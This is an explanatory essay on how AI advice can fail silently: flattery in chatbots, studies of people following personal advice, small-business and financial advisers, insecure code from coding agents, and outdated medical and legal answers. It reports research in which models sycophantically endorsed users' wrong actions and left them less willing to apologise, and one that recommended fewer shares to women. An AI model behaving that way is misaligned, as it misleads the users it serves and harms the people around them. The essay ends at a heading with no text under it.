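The same thing can happen at work when a manager asks a chatbot which of two people to promote and describes one of them as difficult. That employee learns only that someone else got the job. She could have explained that she was "difficult" because she kept reporting a safety problem, but no one asked her.

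### How many people follow the advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues studied what people do after getting personal advice from an AI. Most of the researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. In July 2025 they recruited 2,302 UK adults, broadly representative of the population, to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. About 95% came back for a second session two to three weeks later.

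The trial randomly assigned participants to nine groups. Eight groups talked to a chatbot about a problem with their health, career or relationships. These groups covered every combination of three settings: whether the chatbot had extra safety instructions, whether it was told to give concrete advice, and whether it could see personal details the participant had supplied. The ninth group talked to GPT-4o about hobbies.

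At the second session, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. Access to personal details raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%, and the other two settings made no reliable difference. Over 60% reported following advice that an AI grader rated high-stakes, and people were not noticeably more cautious when more was at stake.

However, 59.5% of the hobby group also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Some presumably tried a book or recipe it suggested, but the figure may also reflect how readily people answer yes to this question. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have misremembered what they did or given the answer that seemed desirable.

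The results for well-being were less impressive. The researchers combined several questionnaires into one score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly worse, relative to where they started, than people who had discussed hobbies. By the second session the difference had practically disappeared (−0.02, with a plausible range from −0.07 to 0.04). People who said they had followed the advice improved more than those who had not, but this was equally true in the hobby group. Perhaps people who are ready to make changes both follow advice and start to feel better.

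The control group also talked to GPT-4o, so the trial compares two kinds of chatbot conversation and cannot show whether the advice was better than a friend's or than no advice. The follow-up was also short. Someone who resigned on the chatbot's advice might feel relieved after three weeks and regret it after a year, or the reverse. Participants also reported only on themselves, so a man could say he felt better after he "set boundaries" with his wife, and the trial would have no record of how it affected her.

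The researchers had a second model screen GPT-4o's messages and replace any that looked harmful, a precaution ordinary users do not have. It caught potentially harmful advice in only 0.09% of messages, which would otherwise have reached 22 participants. Clinicians, careers coaches and counsellors rated about 6,700 examples of advice, from safe to severely harmful, to train the screening model. They often disagreed, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.11 and 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

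Luettgau and colleagues left out the least consistent raters and the examples with the widest disagreement. The screening model then told safe from harmful advice with 96% accuracy in a test that also left out examples rated in the middle of the scale. This result is weak evidence of how well the model judges advice that professionals disagree over, because that advice has no agreed label to test against.

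### Measuring flattery

Disagreement among professionals makes it hard to say when a chatbot is too agreeable. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March, approached the problem by comparing 11 models with people. They counted how often each model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do:

action endorsement rate = replies that endorse the action / (replies that endorse it + replies that reject it)

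The rate excludes replies that take no clear side, so if 40 replies out of 100 endorse the action and 20 reject it, the rate is 67%. Neutral replies were common, and for a typical model only 885 of 3,027 general questions about personal matters produced a reply that counted.

On those general questions, human advisers had a rate of 39%. Cheng and colleagues report that the models' rate was 48% higher, probably meaning percentage points, which would make it 87%. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the community had judged the author to be in the wrong. The models sided with the author in 51% of them. On a third set of statements, about harmful actions such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models' average rate was 47%.

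The Reddit test can detect only one mistake, siding with a poster whom voters had judged to be in the wrong. Voters had judged against every poster in the set, so a model that condemned everyone would score perfectly. The tested models are also no longer current, and newer ones may behave differently. A preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) dates the tests to between March and August 2025.

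### Less willing to apologise

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, participants imagined themselves as a poster on the Reddit forum whom the community had judged to be wrong in a conflict, and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot for eight rounds. Cheng and colleagues had instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and another to treat them as the opposite.

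Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been. They also rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The average of these three answers measured willingness to repair the conflict. The table compares people who got approval with people who got disapproval.

| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
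|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply attributed to a person or an AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Participant's own conflict, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Neither the tone of the advice nor its stated source significantly changed these effects, so labelling the advice as AI-written would probably not help much. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received disapproval.

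The live chat was the most realistic experiment and had the smallest effect, about half a point on the seven-point scale. It is also the hardest to interpret. Nobody had established who was right in these conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. There was also no neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of the gap may come from disapproval making people more contrite. Cheng and colleagues explain that a neutral version was hard to build because people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. They measured intentions and did not check whether anyone apologised.

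### Satisfied users and worse advice

Participants rated the quality of the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher and said they were 13% more likely to return to the source. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people like to think well of themselves, and that approval lets them do so without changing anything.

The participants often described the flattering chatbot as fair or honest, and according to Stanford, they rated both versions equally objective. The models' replies seldom stated outright that users were right, and tended to express approval in neutral, academic language. Flattering replies also mentioned the other person's point of view less often, and someone absorbed in their own side of a quarrel is unlikely to notice that omission.

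A developer that compared the two chatbots by ratings or return visits would therefore choose the one that left people less willing to make peace. Training on immediate ratings also favors responses like that chatbot's.

In the simulated shop, asking customers again later corrected this, because the buyer discovered that her television lacked 8K. A man who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with his brother may never make a comparable discovery. The chatbot tells him he did nothing wrong, so he doesn't apologise, and his brother stops calling. He takes the silence as proof that his brother is unreasonable, and a year later he might rate the advice even more highly. Waiting before asking for a rating helps only if the user has meanwhile learned something that counts against the advice.

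The brother's rating would probably be the opposite, but he has a stake in the quarrel too. Cheng and colleagues compared the models with outsiders for this reason. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, their later reply in *Science* to a letter about their method, they accept that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people expect a chatbot to be an adviser, an editor and an assistant at different times.

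Stanford reports that telling a model to begin with the words "wait a minute" is enough to make it more critical. Getting it to criticize only the people who deserve it is much harder.

### A year with AI companions

The effects of repeated use may take longer to show than those of one conversation. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, twice, an average of 12 months apart. They measured how intensively people used the chatbots, treated them as companions and confided in them.

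People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to continue, and continued use was linked to lower well-being. They also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for most of the link. The link was weak. People whose early use was one standard deviation above average had well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower through continued use, and early use had no significant direct link to later well-being.

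The study didn't randomly assign people to use a companion chatbot. It accounted for how people felt at the start, but it measured their later chatbot use, social life and well-being in the same survey. Someone who lost a job or a partner during the year might have felt worse, gone out less and turned to the chatbot for comfort, which would produce the same pattern even if the chatbot did no harm.

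Only 439 people, or 37%, answered the second survey. The survey may exaggerate the harm if many of the other 743 made friends and lost interest in chatbots, or understate it if some had become too unhappy to reply. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for dropout in some of their models, but any such adjustment depends on assumptions about the people who did not answer.

### Superstitious learning

Managers usually have more figures to go on than people in a quarrel do, but they can still learn the wrong lesson from them. In *Organizational Learning* (1988), Barbara Levitt and James March called it superstitious learning when an organisation draws a firm conclusion from a vivid success or failure but is mistaken about the cause. They point out that almost anything a firm does will seem to work in very good times, and nothing will in very bad times.

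Suppose 100 shopkeepers ask a chatbot how to increase sales. It tells them to repaint their shop fronts, which has no effect on customers. The local economy is booming and 80% of shops would have grown anyway, so 80 of the shopkeepers conclude that paint works. They may repaint every year and recommend it to others. In a slump, when only 20% of shops grow, most would correctly conclude that repainting was a waste of money, but they too would be mistaking the effect of the economy for the effect of the paint.

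The timing of requests for advice also makes the advice hard to evaluate. A shopkeeper is most likely to ask after an unusually bad month, and the next month will probably be better whatever she does. To judge whether repainting her shop helped, she would need to know that 80% of the shops that were not repainted had grown too.

### An AI adviser for small businesses in Kenya

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues made that kind of comparison in a five-month experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. (The HBS AI Institute at Harvard later put the number at over 300.) The researchers randomly chose which entrepreneurs got a business assistant that ran on GPT-4, then compared the two groups' revenues and profits.

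The version in *Management Science*, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect. But the assistant made entrepreneurs whose businesses were doing badly at the start do nearly 10% worse, while those who were doing well may have gained over 15%. If the two groups were the same size, a 10% loss and a 15% gain would average to a 2.5% gain, which is small enough to go undetected amid the ordinary ups and downs of small businesses.

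The two groups seemed to ask similar questions and receive similar advice, but they differed in which suggestions they carried out. A strong business owner who receives five ideas can perhaps tell which two suit her customers, while a weaker one may choose a price cut she can't afford. A developer who read the saved conversations would find no sign of who was about to lose money.

Nor would the owners themselves have known. One whose profits fell by 10% could easily have blamed the season or a new competitor.

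*Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, describes a partner in a contracting firm who used AI to help write a proposal in a field the partners did not know well. The partner believed the result went "far far beyond" what many experienced people could have contributed. That may be true, but it is hard for someone without experience in a field to judge.

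### Financial advice for the next forty years

A 25-year-old who asks a chatbot how much to save for retirement will find out at about 65 whether the amount was enough. Taha Choukhmane of MIT and three colleagues used a simulation instead of waiting. According to MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026), they asked 1,000 people to write prompts for an AI financial adviser. They created simulated people with different incomes, savings and jobs, and gave ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash prompts from real people in similar situations. They then turned the replies into financial decisions for simulated lives from age 22 to 90, with random events.

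Simulated people who followed the advice came closer than real people do to what standard economic models recommend. They saved more while working, invested in diversified share funds and reduced their holdings of shares after 45. The advice was weaker on how to adjust spending when income suddenly changed, when to rebalance investments and how to draw down savings in retirement. A satisfied 35-year-old user would have had no reason to notice the weak advice on retirement spending.

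The results also depended on who wrote the prompt. Advice based on prompts from people with low financial literacy led to nearly $50,000 less wealth at age 60 than advice based on prompts from people with high literacy, with income and investment returns held constant. Women's prompts led to nearly $60,000 less than men's. About two-thirds of that gap came from differences in how women and men wrote. The rest arose because the AI recommended fewer shares when the same prompt was labeled as written by a woman. No single user could have discovered these gaps, because each user sees only the answer to their own question.

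The simulation supplies the missing alternatives, but it has to assume how investments will perform and what people want from their money. Fewer shares usually mean less risk as well as less wealth on average, so someone who dislikes risk might prefer the advice that scored $60,000 lower. MIT Sloan notes that the AI may have been making reasonable guesses about women's preferences or circumstances, in which case it could have told users so.

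### Judging the reasoning

People can often judge advice without waiting for its outcome. A sensible decision can turn out badly, and a gambler who puts his savings on one horse has decided badly even if the horse wins. A reader of the advice to the woman in Leeds could check whether it took her partner's job into account, gave reasons for staying, and suggested a step she could reverse, such as renting in London for three months before giving up her home. In the financial study, the AI discussed access to cash in 83% of its answers, although only 6% of users had raised it, and this counts in the advice's favour however the stock market performs.

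Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Gives Advice*, found that AI does well on this kind of test. For each of 50 requests for help from a Reddit forum about self-discipline, they collected two highly rated human replies and replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. Teachers, fitness coaches, counsellors and others with experience giving advice judged the replies without being told who had written them. These judges ranked both models' replies above even the most popular human reply, and the gap widened when they considered long-term benefit.

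The raters were not seeking approval, so flattery should have affected them less than it would the person asking for advice. But they were only predicting the long-term benefit, because Kumar and colleagues did not follow the people who had asked. They also read only one side of each story, and a reply can be well reasoned but still rest on a manager's unfair description of an employee.

Many people also have no better adviser. Choukhmane points out that human financial advisers can be expensive, biased or subject to conflicts of interest, and plenty of people cannot afford one. Advice from a friend is free, but friends may flatter too. Cheng and colleagues compared chatbots with strangers who had no stake in the conflict, and say it is still unknown whether people closer to the user would differ more or less from the models.

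An imperfect chatbot may well be better than nothing for someone with nobody to ask, but this needs testing with the people concerned. In Kenya, the entrepreneurs with the weakest businesses earned less with the AI assistant than they would have without it, although they probably had the most to gain from a good adviser.

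## Security flaws that stay silent until they are exploited

In computer security, people usually agree on what counts as a bad outcome. If a stranger copies a clinic's patient records, the clinic's security has failed. But no period without a known break-in, however long, can prove that the clinic's systems are secure. Even after ten years, they may have a flaw that no attacker has found, or one that an attacker has used without anyone noticing.

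### Advice that experience cannot refute

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) shows that the same asymmetry affects security advice. Suppose an expert says that a password must have at least 12 characters to be secure. To refute this, someone would have to find a shorter password that is secure. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this doesn't refute the claim, because someone might guess the password tomorrow.

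A security rule is sufficient if no system that follows it will ever suffer a break-in, so one break-in at a system that follows the rule refutes the claim that it is sufficient. The rule is necessary if every system that will never suffer a break-in follows it. To refute the claim that it is necessary, someone would need an example of a system that doesn't follow the rule and will never suffer a break-in. Nobody can ever observe that a system will never suffer a break-in, because that depends on the future.

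A new kind of attack can therefore justify a new security rule, but years of safety without an old rule do not justify dropping it. Herley concludes that wasteful rules accumulate and that nobody can rank them by importance. The rules may also become impossible to follow together. He cites a calculation that someone with 100 accounts and a different strong password for each would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 places of π.

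A more modest claim, such as "changing passwords regularly improves security", has a similar problem. Researchers could compare people who change their passwords regularly with people who don't. If they found no difference, a defender of the rule could reply that it is a backup that hasn't been needed yet, or that the attack is too rare to show in the data. The second reply may well be right. If an attack succeeds against one user in a million each year and the rule halves that risk, researchers would need to follow about 47 million people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

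Herley's remedy is to state in advance when a rule should make a visible difference. For example, an expert might make the testable prediction that after thieves steal a company's passwords, staff who had changed theirs in the previous three months will suffer fewer break-ins than the rest. Herley's claim is that nobody gets feedback on whether untested rules work, not that the rules are worthless.

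### The end of forced password changes

For many years, organisations made people change their passwords every few months, reasoning that a stolen password would soon stop working. In 2016, Herley could find no organisation that supported this or the other common password rules with either evidence of better outcomes or a testable claim. In 2006, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had listed assumptions under which some of the rules would be necessary, but made clear that it had no empirical support for them.

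NIST changed its position in June 2017, when it advised organisations not to require regular password changes. The current version of that advice, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), strengthened the wording from "should not" to "shall not". Organisations should still make people change a password if there is evidence that someone has stolen it.

*Ten quick tips for staying safe online* explains that people who must change their passwords every three months tend to choose ones that are easy to remember, and therefore easy to guess. Researchers can observe this directly, so the argument against forced changes did not depend on proving that anyone's old password was secure. Herley's statement that no possible observation can justify dropping a security measure is therefore slightly too strong, and he allows in the same paper that worse outcomes among people who follow a rule would count against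 it.

Even so, the old advice to change passwords regularly lasted a long time. When NIST published a draft of the new version of its password standard in 2024, many people thought the advice against regular changes was new, according to the blog post *NIST SP800-63B-4 2pd password standards have been followed since 2017*. Some websites still ask users to change their passwords regularly.

### How long flaws stay in software

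Software developers keep a dated history of every change to their code, so researchers can often work out when a flaw first appeared. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) measured the time between the change that introduced each security flaw and the change that removed it in 11 widely used open-source projects. For most flaws, the study had to estimate when the flaw was introduced. In a test on 1,171 flaws with a known origin, its method overestimated the average lifetime by 117 days, or about 9%.

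| Software | Average lifetime of a flaw | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium (the basis of Google Chrome) | 2.1 years | 1.6 years |
| Firefox | 3.7 years | 3.0 years |
| Linux kernel | 4.7 years | 3.7 years |
| OpenSSL (encryption for internet traffic) | 7.1 years | 6.9 years |
| All flaws in the 11 projects | 4.1 years | 3.0 years |

The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, so the share of flaws still in the code after *t* years is about

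e^(−*t*/4.1)

Under this distribution, 78% of flaws are still undiscovered after one year, 30% after five and 9% after ten. A flaw's chance of being discovered in the coming year is about 22% whatever its age, even if it has already gone unnoticed for ten years.

Like the average time to exoneration, these figures cover only errors that were discovered. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) found a median of 4.2 years in three encryption libraries and calls its figures lower bounds for this reason.

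Most of the delay in fixing a security flaw comes before anyone knows about it. In *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, estimated that a flaw typically went undisclosed for 218 weeks and was then fixed in 4.4 weeks. GitHub says the first figure is probably too high, because it had to assume that a flaw was present in every version that might have been affected.

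It is harder to say whether the delay is getting shorter. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average age of flaws when they were fixed rose by about 43 days a year. They think it more likely that developers were adding flaws at least as fast as they fixed them than that developers were clearing a backlog of old flaws and adding few new ones, which would be good news. Clearing a backlog should have changed the shape of the age distribution, but the shape stayed the same.

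Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, reached a more hopeful conclusion from about 125,000 Linux kernel bugs of all kinds, few of them listed as security flaws. The share that developers found within a year rose from 0% for bugs introduced in 2010 to 69% for those introduced in 2022. Some of this improvement is probably real, but the 0% is hard to believe. Qu relied on a label that links each repair to the change that caused the bug, and kernel developers adopted that label only a few years after 2010, so quick repairs from 2010 would seldom have it. The 69% may also be too high, because it leaves out bugs from 2022 that nobody has found yet.

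### How long intruders go unnoticed

After an attacker exploits a flaw, the victim still has to notice the intrusion. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) puts the median time from intrusion to discovery at 14 days in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. These figures cover only the break-ins that Mandiant, a Google-owned company, investigated.

The median is so short partly because some attackers want the victim to know. Ransomware criminals typically lock a victim's files and demand payment, and in 44% of ransomware cases the victim learned of the intrusion from them. The median was 122 days both for espionage, where attackers have no reason to reveal themselves, and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who typically get hired under false identities.

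A long delay can also destroy the evidence. Intrusions involving one stealthy program lasted 393 days on average, but many organisations keep activity records for only 90 days. If such an organisation finds an intruder after 393 days, it has already lost the records of the first 303, which would have shown how the intruder got in and perhaps what was taken.

### Code that works and is insecure

Suppose the programmer who wanted to sort invoices next asks the chatbot for a function that shows customers their invoices. Her test logs in as a customer, requests that customer's invoice and gets it. The function would pass the same test if it showed every invoice to anyone who asked. A functional test checks that a program does what its users want, but security depends on what the program prevents other people from doing. Nobody told the chatbot who was allowed to see which invoices, so the missing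 check is an error of omission.

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, measured how often AI coding agents, which write, run and correct code with little supervision, make such mistakes. They started from 150 real flaws, removed the code around each one and asked six agents to rewrite it from a description of what it should do. They removed code at three scales, from a single function to a large part of a project, giving 450 tasks. The descriptions never mentioned security. Hidden tests then scored separately whether the code worked and whether it was secure.

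The researchers accepted a set of tests only if the original, flawed code passed all the functional tests and failed the security test. Every task therefore starts with a flaw that ordinary testing could not have revealed.

The agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%. Wu and colleagues then gave four of the agents the same tasks with an added sentence asking for code that was secure and "free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

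| Agent's model | Working | Working and secure | Working and secure, with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

The reminder helped three of the four considerably, with little effect on whether the code worked. But it did little for flaws that depend on an unwritten policy. Without the reminder, agents avoided 34.3% of memory-handling flaws, where a careful programmer adds the necessary check by habit. Where the program had to withhold information from some users, they succeeded in 1 of 144 attempts (0.7%).

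These percentages do not apply to ordinary programming, because Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured difficult cases and human developers had already made the mistake in every one. The original human code would have scored zero on security, so the study does not show that people write safer code than AI. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba's Qwen team. The team's model was used to help write the tests and was also one of the six tested, finishing in the middle.

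Other tests found smaller gaps. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) gave 48 tasks to the coding agent Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5. The code worked in 94.2% of attempts, and both worked and was secure in 86.7%. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports that 86.2% of programs worked and 56.1% were also secure on BaxBench, a set of 392 tasks in building the server side of web applications.

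About 8% of working programs had a security flaw in the first of these studies, 35% in the second and 72% for GPT-5.6-Sol in the study by Wu and colleagues. The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference. Even in the easiest set, all five attempts at six of the 48 tasks produced insecure code, so trying again would not have helped.

### Using AI to look for flaws

AI can also help people find flaws. Wu and colleagues suggest having a second model review the first one's work. They found that at least one of the six agents wrote secure code for 44% of the tasks, compared with 25.1% for the best single agent. The 44% is an upper limit on what choosing among the six versions could achieve, because a user without the hidden security tests would not know which version to keep.

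Qu trained a model on Linux kernel changes up to 2023 to recognise those that introduce bugs. When tested on changes from 2024, it caught 92.2% of the harmful ones and flagged 1.2% of those labelled safe. That label means only that nobody has yet traced a bug to the change, a form of the selective labels problem, so some of the apparent false alarms may be correct.

Her model also assigned a 72% risk to a change from August 2006 that caused a memory leak, which developers found and fixed 19 years later. It did so after the fix, so this does not show that the model would have found the bug by itself. A harder test is to search for flaws that nobody knows about and report them to the software's developers, who can confirm each one without trusting the AI or the company that built it.

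### Reproducing, cataloguing and repairing

Developers can do this because software flaws are unusually easy to check once someone has found them. A developer can run the same version of a program with the same input, see the flaw before it has harmed anyone, then change the code and run the test again. In medicine, nobody can rerun a patient's life to see whether he would have had a stroke if he had kept taking his tablets.

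The other steps of the correction chain are also stronger than in most fields. The history of the code often shows which change introduced the flaw. Companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find and report flaws. Since 1999, a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) has given each listed flaw its own number, which lets users of the software check whether it affects them. One repair can protect millions of users, whereas a doctor who corrects a habit helps only her own patients.

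*Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as scientific theories do. Bounties and catalogues supply those counterexamples. They are good at showing that a protection is missing but cannot show that one is unnecessary, so they do not solve the problem Herley described.

A repair can also come too late. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that in 2025 attackers began using new flaws an estimated average of seven days before a repair was available. Users then have to install the repair, and installing it does not recover data that an intruder has already copied.

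Some repairs are themselves wrong. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) found that developers usually discovered an incomplete repair to the Linux kernel within 50 to 200 days, but took 1,564 days to notice one spelling error. A developer also introduced the 19-year-old memory leak while fixing a different bug, and the leak appeared only after about 20 minutes of running a particular test repeatedly.

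## Correct answers that become wrong when laws and evidence change

An answer is stale if it was once correct and no longer is. Unlike a security flaw, which is in the code from the day a developer writes it, the error in stale advice was not there when the advice was given. For example, until the end of 2024, a German tenant who wanted to object to the termination of a lease because of hardship had to send a letter signed by hand. Since 1 January 2025, an email has been enough. A lawyer who said in December 2024 that an email would not be enough was right, but the same advice was wrong a month later.

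An answer is therefore correct only relative to a date. For medical advice, that is normally the day the patient acts on it. For a legal question, it is usually the day of the event in dispute, which may be years before anyone asks. The date can go wrong in four ways, and looking up the newest rule fixes only half of them:

| What goes wrong | Example | Does the newest rule help? |
|---|---|---|
| The rule changed after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains nothing | A model trained in mid-2024 tells a tenant that the email she sent in February 2025 is invalid | Yes |
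| The model has learned both versions and gives the old one | A model trained in 2026 tells her the same | Yes |
| The model applies the new rule to a case that the old one governs | A model tells a tenant that the email she sent in 2023 was valid | No, it causes the mistake |
| The population changed and the rule did not | Doctors still treat everyone who tests positive for an infection that has become rare | No, there is no newer rule |

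A change in the population a rule is applied to is the easiest kind of change to overlook. Suppose a test catches 90% of people with an infection and correctly clears 95% of people without it. If 10% of those tested have the infection, 67% of positive results are true, and treating everyone who tests positive may be sensible. If vaccination reduces the share to 1%, only 15% of positive results are true, and most of the people treated are uninfected. A doctor who checks whether the rule to treat every positive result is still in force will find that it is. A personnel manager has the same problem when the pool of applicants changes without his noticing.

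### How fast medical evidence goes out of date

A systematic review collects and assesses all the studies on a question, and doctors often rely on such reviews when they write guidelines. Shojania and colleagues (2007), in *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, took 100 reviews published between 1995 and 2005 and measured how long it was before new evidence justified an update. Shojania and colleagues found a median of 5.5 years. If *h* is the median life, the share out of date after *t* years is

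1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*)

With *h* at 5.5, this gives 17% after 18 months, 22% after two years and 47% after five. The measured share after two years was 23%.

Like the formula for security flaws, this one assumes a constant yearly rate, whatever the age. It also wrongly assumes that every review is current when published. Pan, Ge and colleagues (2023) write in *PROTOCOL*, a plan for a study of publication delays, that 7% of the reviews were already out of date by then. The 7%, the 23% and the median imply that about 9% of the reviews still current went out of date in each of the first two years, and about 12% a year after that, so a constant rate is a fair approximation.

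An out-of-date review can still give correct advice, however. Shojania and colleagues looked for new analyses, guidelines, textbook editions and major trials whose findings differed from the review's. *A surveillance system to assess the need for updating systematic reviews* (Ahmadzai, Newberry and colleagues, 2013) used criteria from the same research group, under which a 50% change in the estimated size of an effect can be enough to suggest that a review needs updating. A drug may still be the best choice when its benefit turns out to be half as large. Cochrane, an international organisation, produces and updates systematic reviews. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results* reports that only 3% to 9% of Cochrane's updates change the results and conclusions. The 17% is better read as the share of advice that needs rechecking than as the share that would now harm someone.

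Reviews go out of date faster in fields where researchers publish a lot. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* (Hair, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) cites a median of just under three years for these fields, which means that about 29% of reviews are out of date after 18 months. Recommendations in clinical guidelines seem to last longer. About 22% need updating after four years, which corresponds to a median life of about 11 years.

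The formula fits law poorly because laws change on particular days. China's Civil Code replaced nine statutes on 1 January 2021, so a set of answers about Chinese contract law that was almost entirely current the day before could have become largely out of date overnight.

### Which guideline, and from which year?

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, built the TempoMed-Bench test from real changes in medical guidelines. They used language models to find recommendations that an organisation had changed between two editions of its guidelines, and turned these changes into 721 multiple-choice questions. Each question offers the current recommendation, the old one, two other plausible treatments or tests, and "I don't know".

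Two versions of one question describe the same 45-year-old Korean woman, who has a body mass index (BMI) of 24.2, a waist of 87 cm, diabetes and a fatty liver, and asks whether she is obese. Under the 2022 guideline of the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity, she is not, because her BMI is below 25. Under the 2024 guideline, her doctor should use her waist measurement to confirm that she has excess fat, and diagnose clinical obesity because of her diabetes and fatty liver.

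GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the old one 15.1% and one of the other two options 2.9%. The remaining answers were unusable or "I don't know". When it chose a wrong recommendation, it chose the outdated one 84% of the time. GPT-4.1 did about as well as GPT-5. GPT-4o chose the current recommendation only 45% of the time, but it answered "I don't know" 37% of the time.

Accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines became more recent, rather than holding steady up to the knowledge cutoff and then collapsing. Guan and colleagues suggest that older guidelines appear more often in training data because more people have cited them. A user who checks only that a guideline came out before the model's cutoff may therefore be too confident that the model will use it.

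The models were less accurate on older guidelines, which are needed to judge whether a doctor acted properly in 2022, for example. When a question asked for the older guideline by year, accuracy was 25% to 54% of the accuracy for the current one. In a smaller test, the models had to identify whether a recommendation matched the latest guideline available in each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old recommendation to the new one at the right point in 3.6% of cases, apparently 2 out of 55.

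Language models also wrote and checked the questions, so some may be faulty. Every question named the organisation and the year, but a patient who asks whether she is overweight names neither, so outdated answers may be more common in ordinary use.

Search tools did not reliably fix the problem. With a set of biomedical tools called ToolUniverse, GPT-5's score rose from 79.7% to 85.3% on current recommendations and from 37.7% to 51.9% on old ones. (The starting score is higher here than in the main test, which also rearranged the answer options.) With another system, Biomni, GPT-5's score on current recommendations fell to 76.6%. In one failure that Guan and colleagues examined, the model found the right guideline but still answered wrongly, which they attribute to other retrieved pages that conflicted with it.

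### Searching only the law in force at the time

One way to avoid such conflicts is to remove the wrong versions before they reach the model. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, tested this on German law. A program finds the date of the facts in the question, and the model identifies the statute that applies. The program then discards every version of the statute not in force on that date. From the remaining versions, it selects relevant paragraphs, either by comparing their text with the question or by letting the model choose from the table of contents. The model then receives those paragraphs and answers the question.

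To test the method, Prior and colleagues had a model write questions about changes to six statutes. A lawyer and two senior law students accepted 312 of the 697 questions. Of these, 115 concern changes after November 2024, including one about the tenant's email. The other 197 concern older events governed by an earlier version of the law. In one of them, a police officer stops a driver who smells of alcohol on 3 March 2017 and orders a blood sample without asking the judge, who is on duty and available. The order was unlawful because the exception for drink-driving took effect only on 24 August 2017, so a model that relies on the current code will wrongly answer that the officer was right.

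They tested five models in four settings: without tools, with web search, and with the two kinds of date-filtered retrieval. The table shows how often the conclusion was fully correct, leaving out the 84 questions about older events that require several provisions.

| Model and questions | No tools | Web search | Date-filtered retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, recent changes | 40% | 47% | 83% |
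| Claude Sonnet 3.7, recent changes | 24% | 63% | 83–87% |
| GPT-5.2, older events | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older events | 35% | 64% | 79–81% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, older events | 37% | 40% | 44–50% |

Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would be right about half the time. Without tools, both models did worse than that on recent changes, probably in part because the questions were designed so that the old rule gives the wrong answer. GPT-5.1 never declined to answer these questions. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the models without tools, since they were instructed to rely only on the legal texts provided and were given none.

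Web search helped some models a lot and others hardly at all. Among older events, it also did better on the more recent ones, with average scores 0.20 to 0.24 points higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) for events after October 2014 than for earlier ones. Search engines tend to return the current version of a law, which is what most people want.

Every model in the table did best with date-filtered retrieval, and accuracy dropped substantially when Prior and colleagues removed the date filter for some of the questions. But some answers reached the correct conclusion through flawed reasoning. On recent changes, the reasoning was fully correct in only 46% to 51% of answers with date-filtered retrieval, and in none of the answers without tools. Another model graded these answers, but its grades agreed well with a legal expert's on a sample of 192.

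The method also needs a database of every past version of the law, with dates. Germany has no official machine-readable one, so Prior and colleagues used a private website. The question must also contain the right date, and someone who writes "my landlord refused my email" has not given one.

### New law applied to old cases

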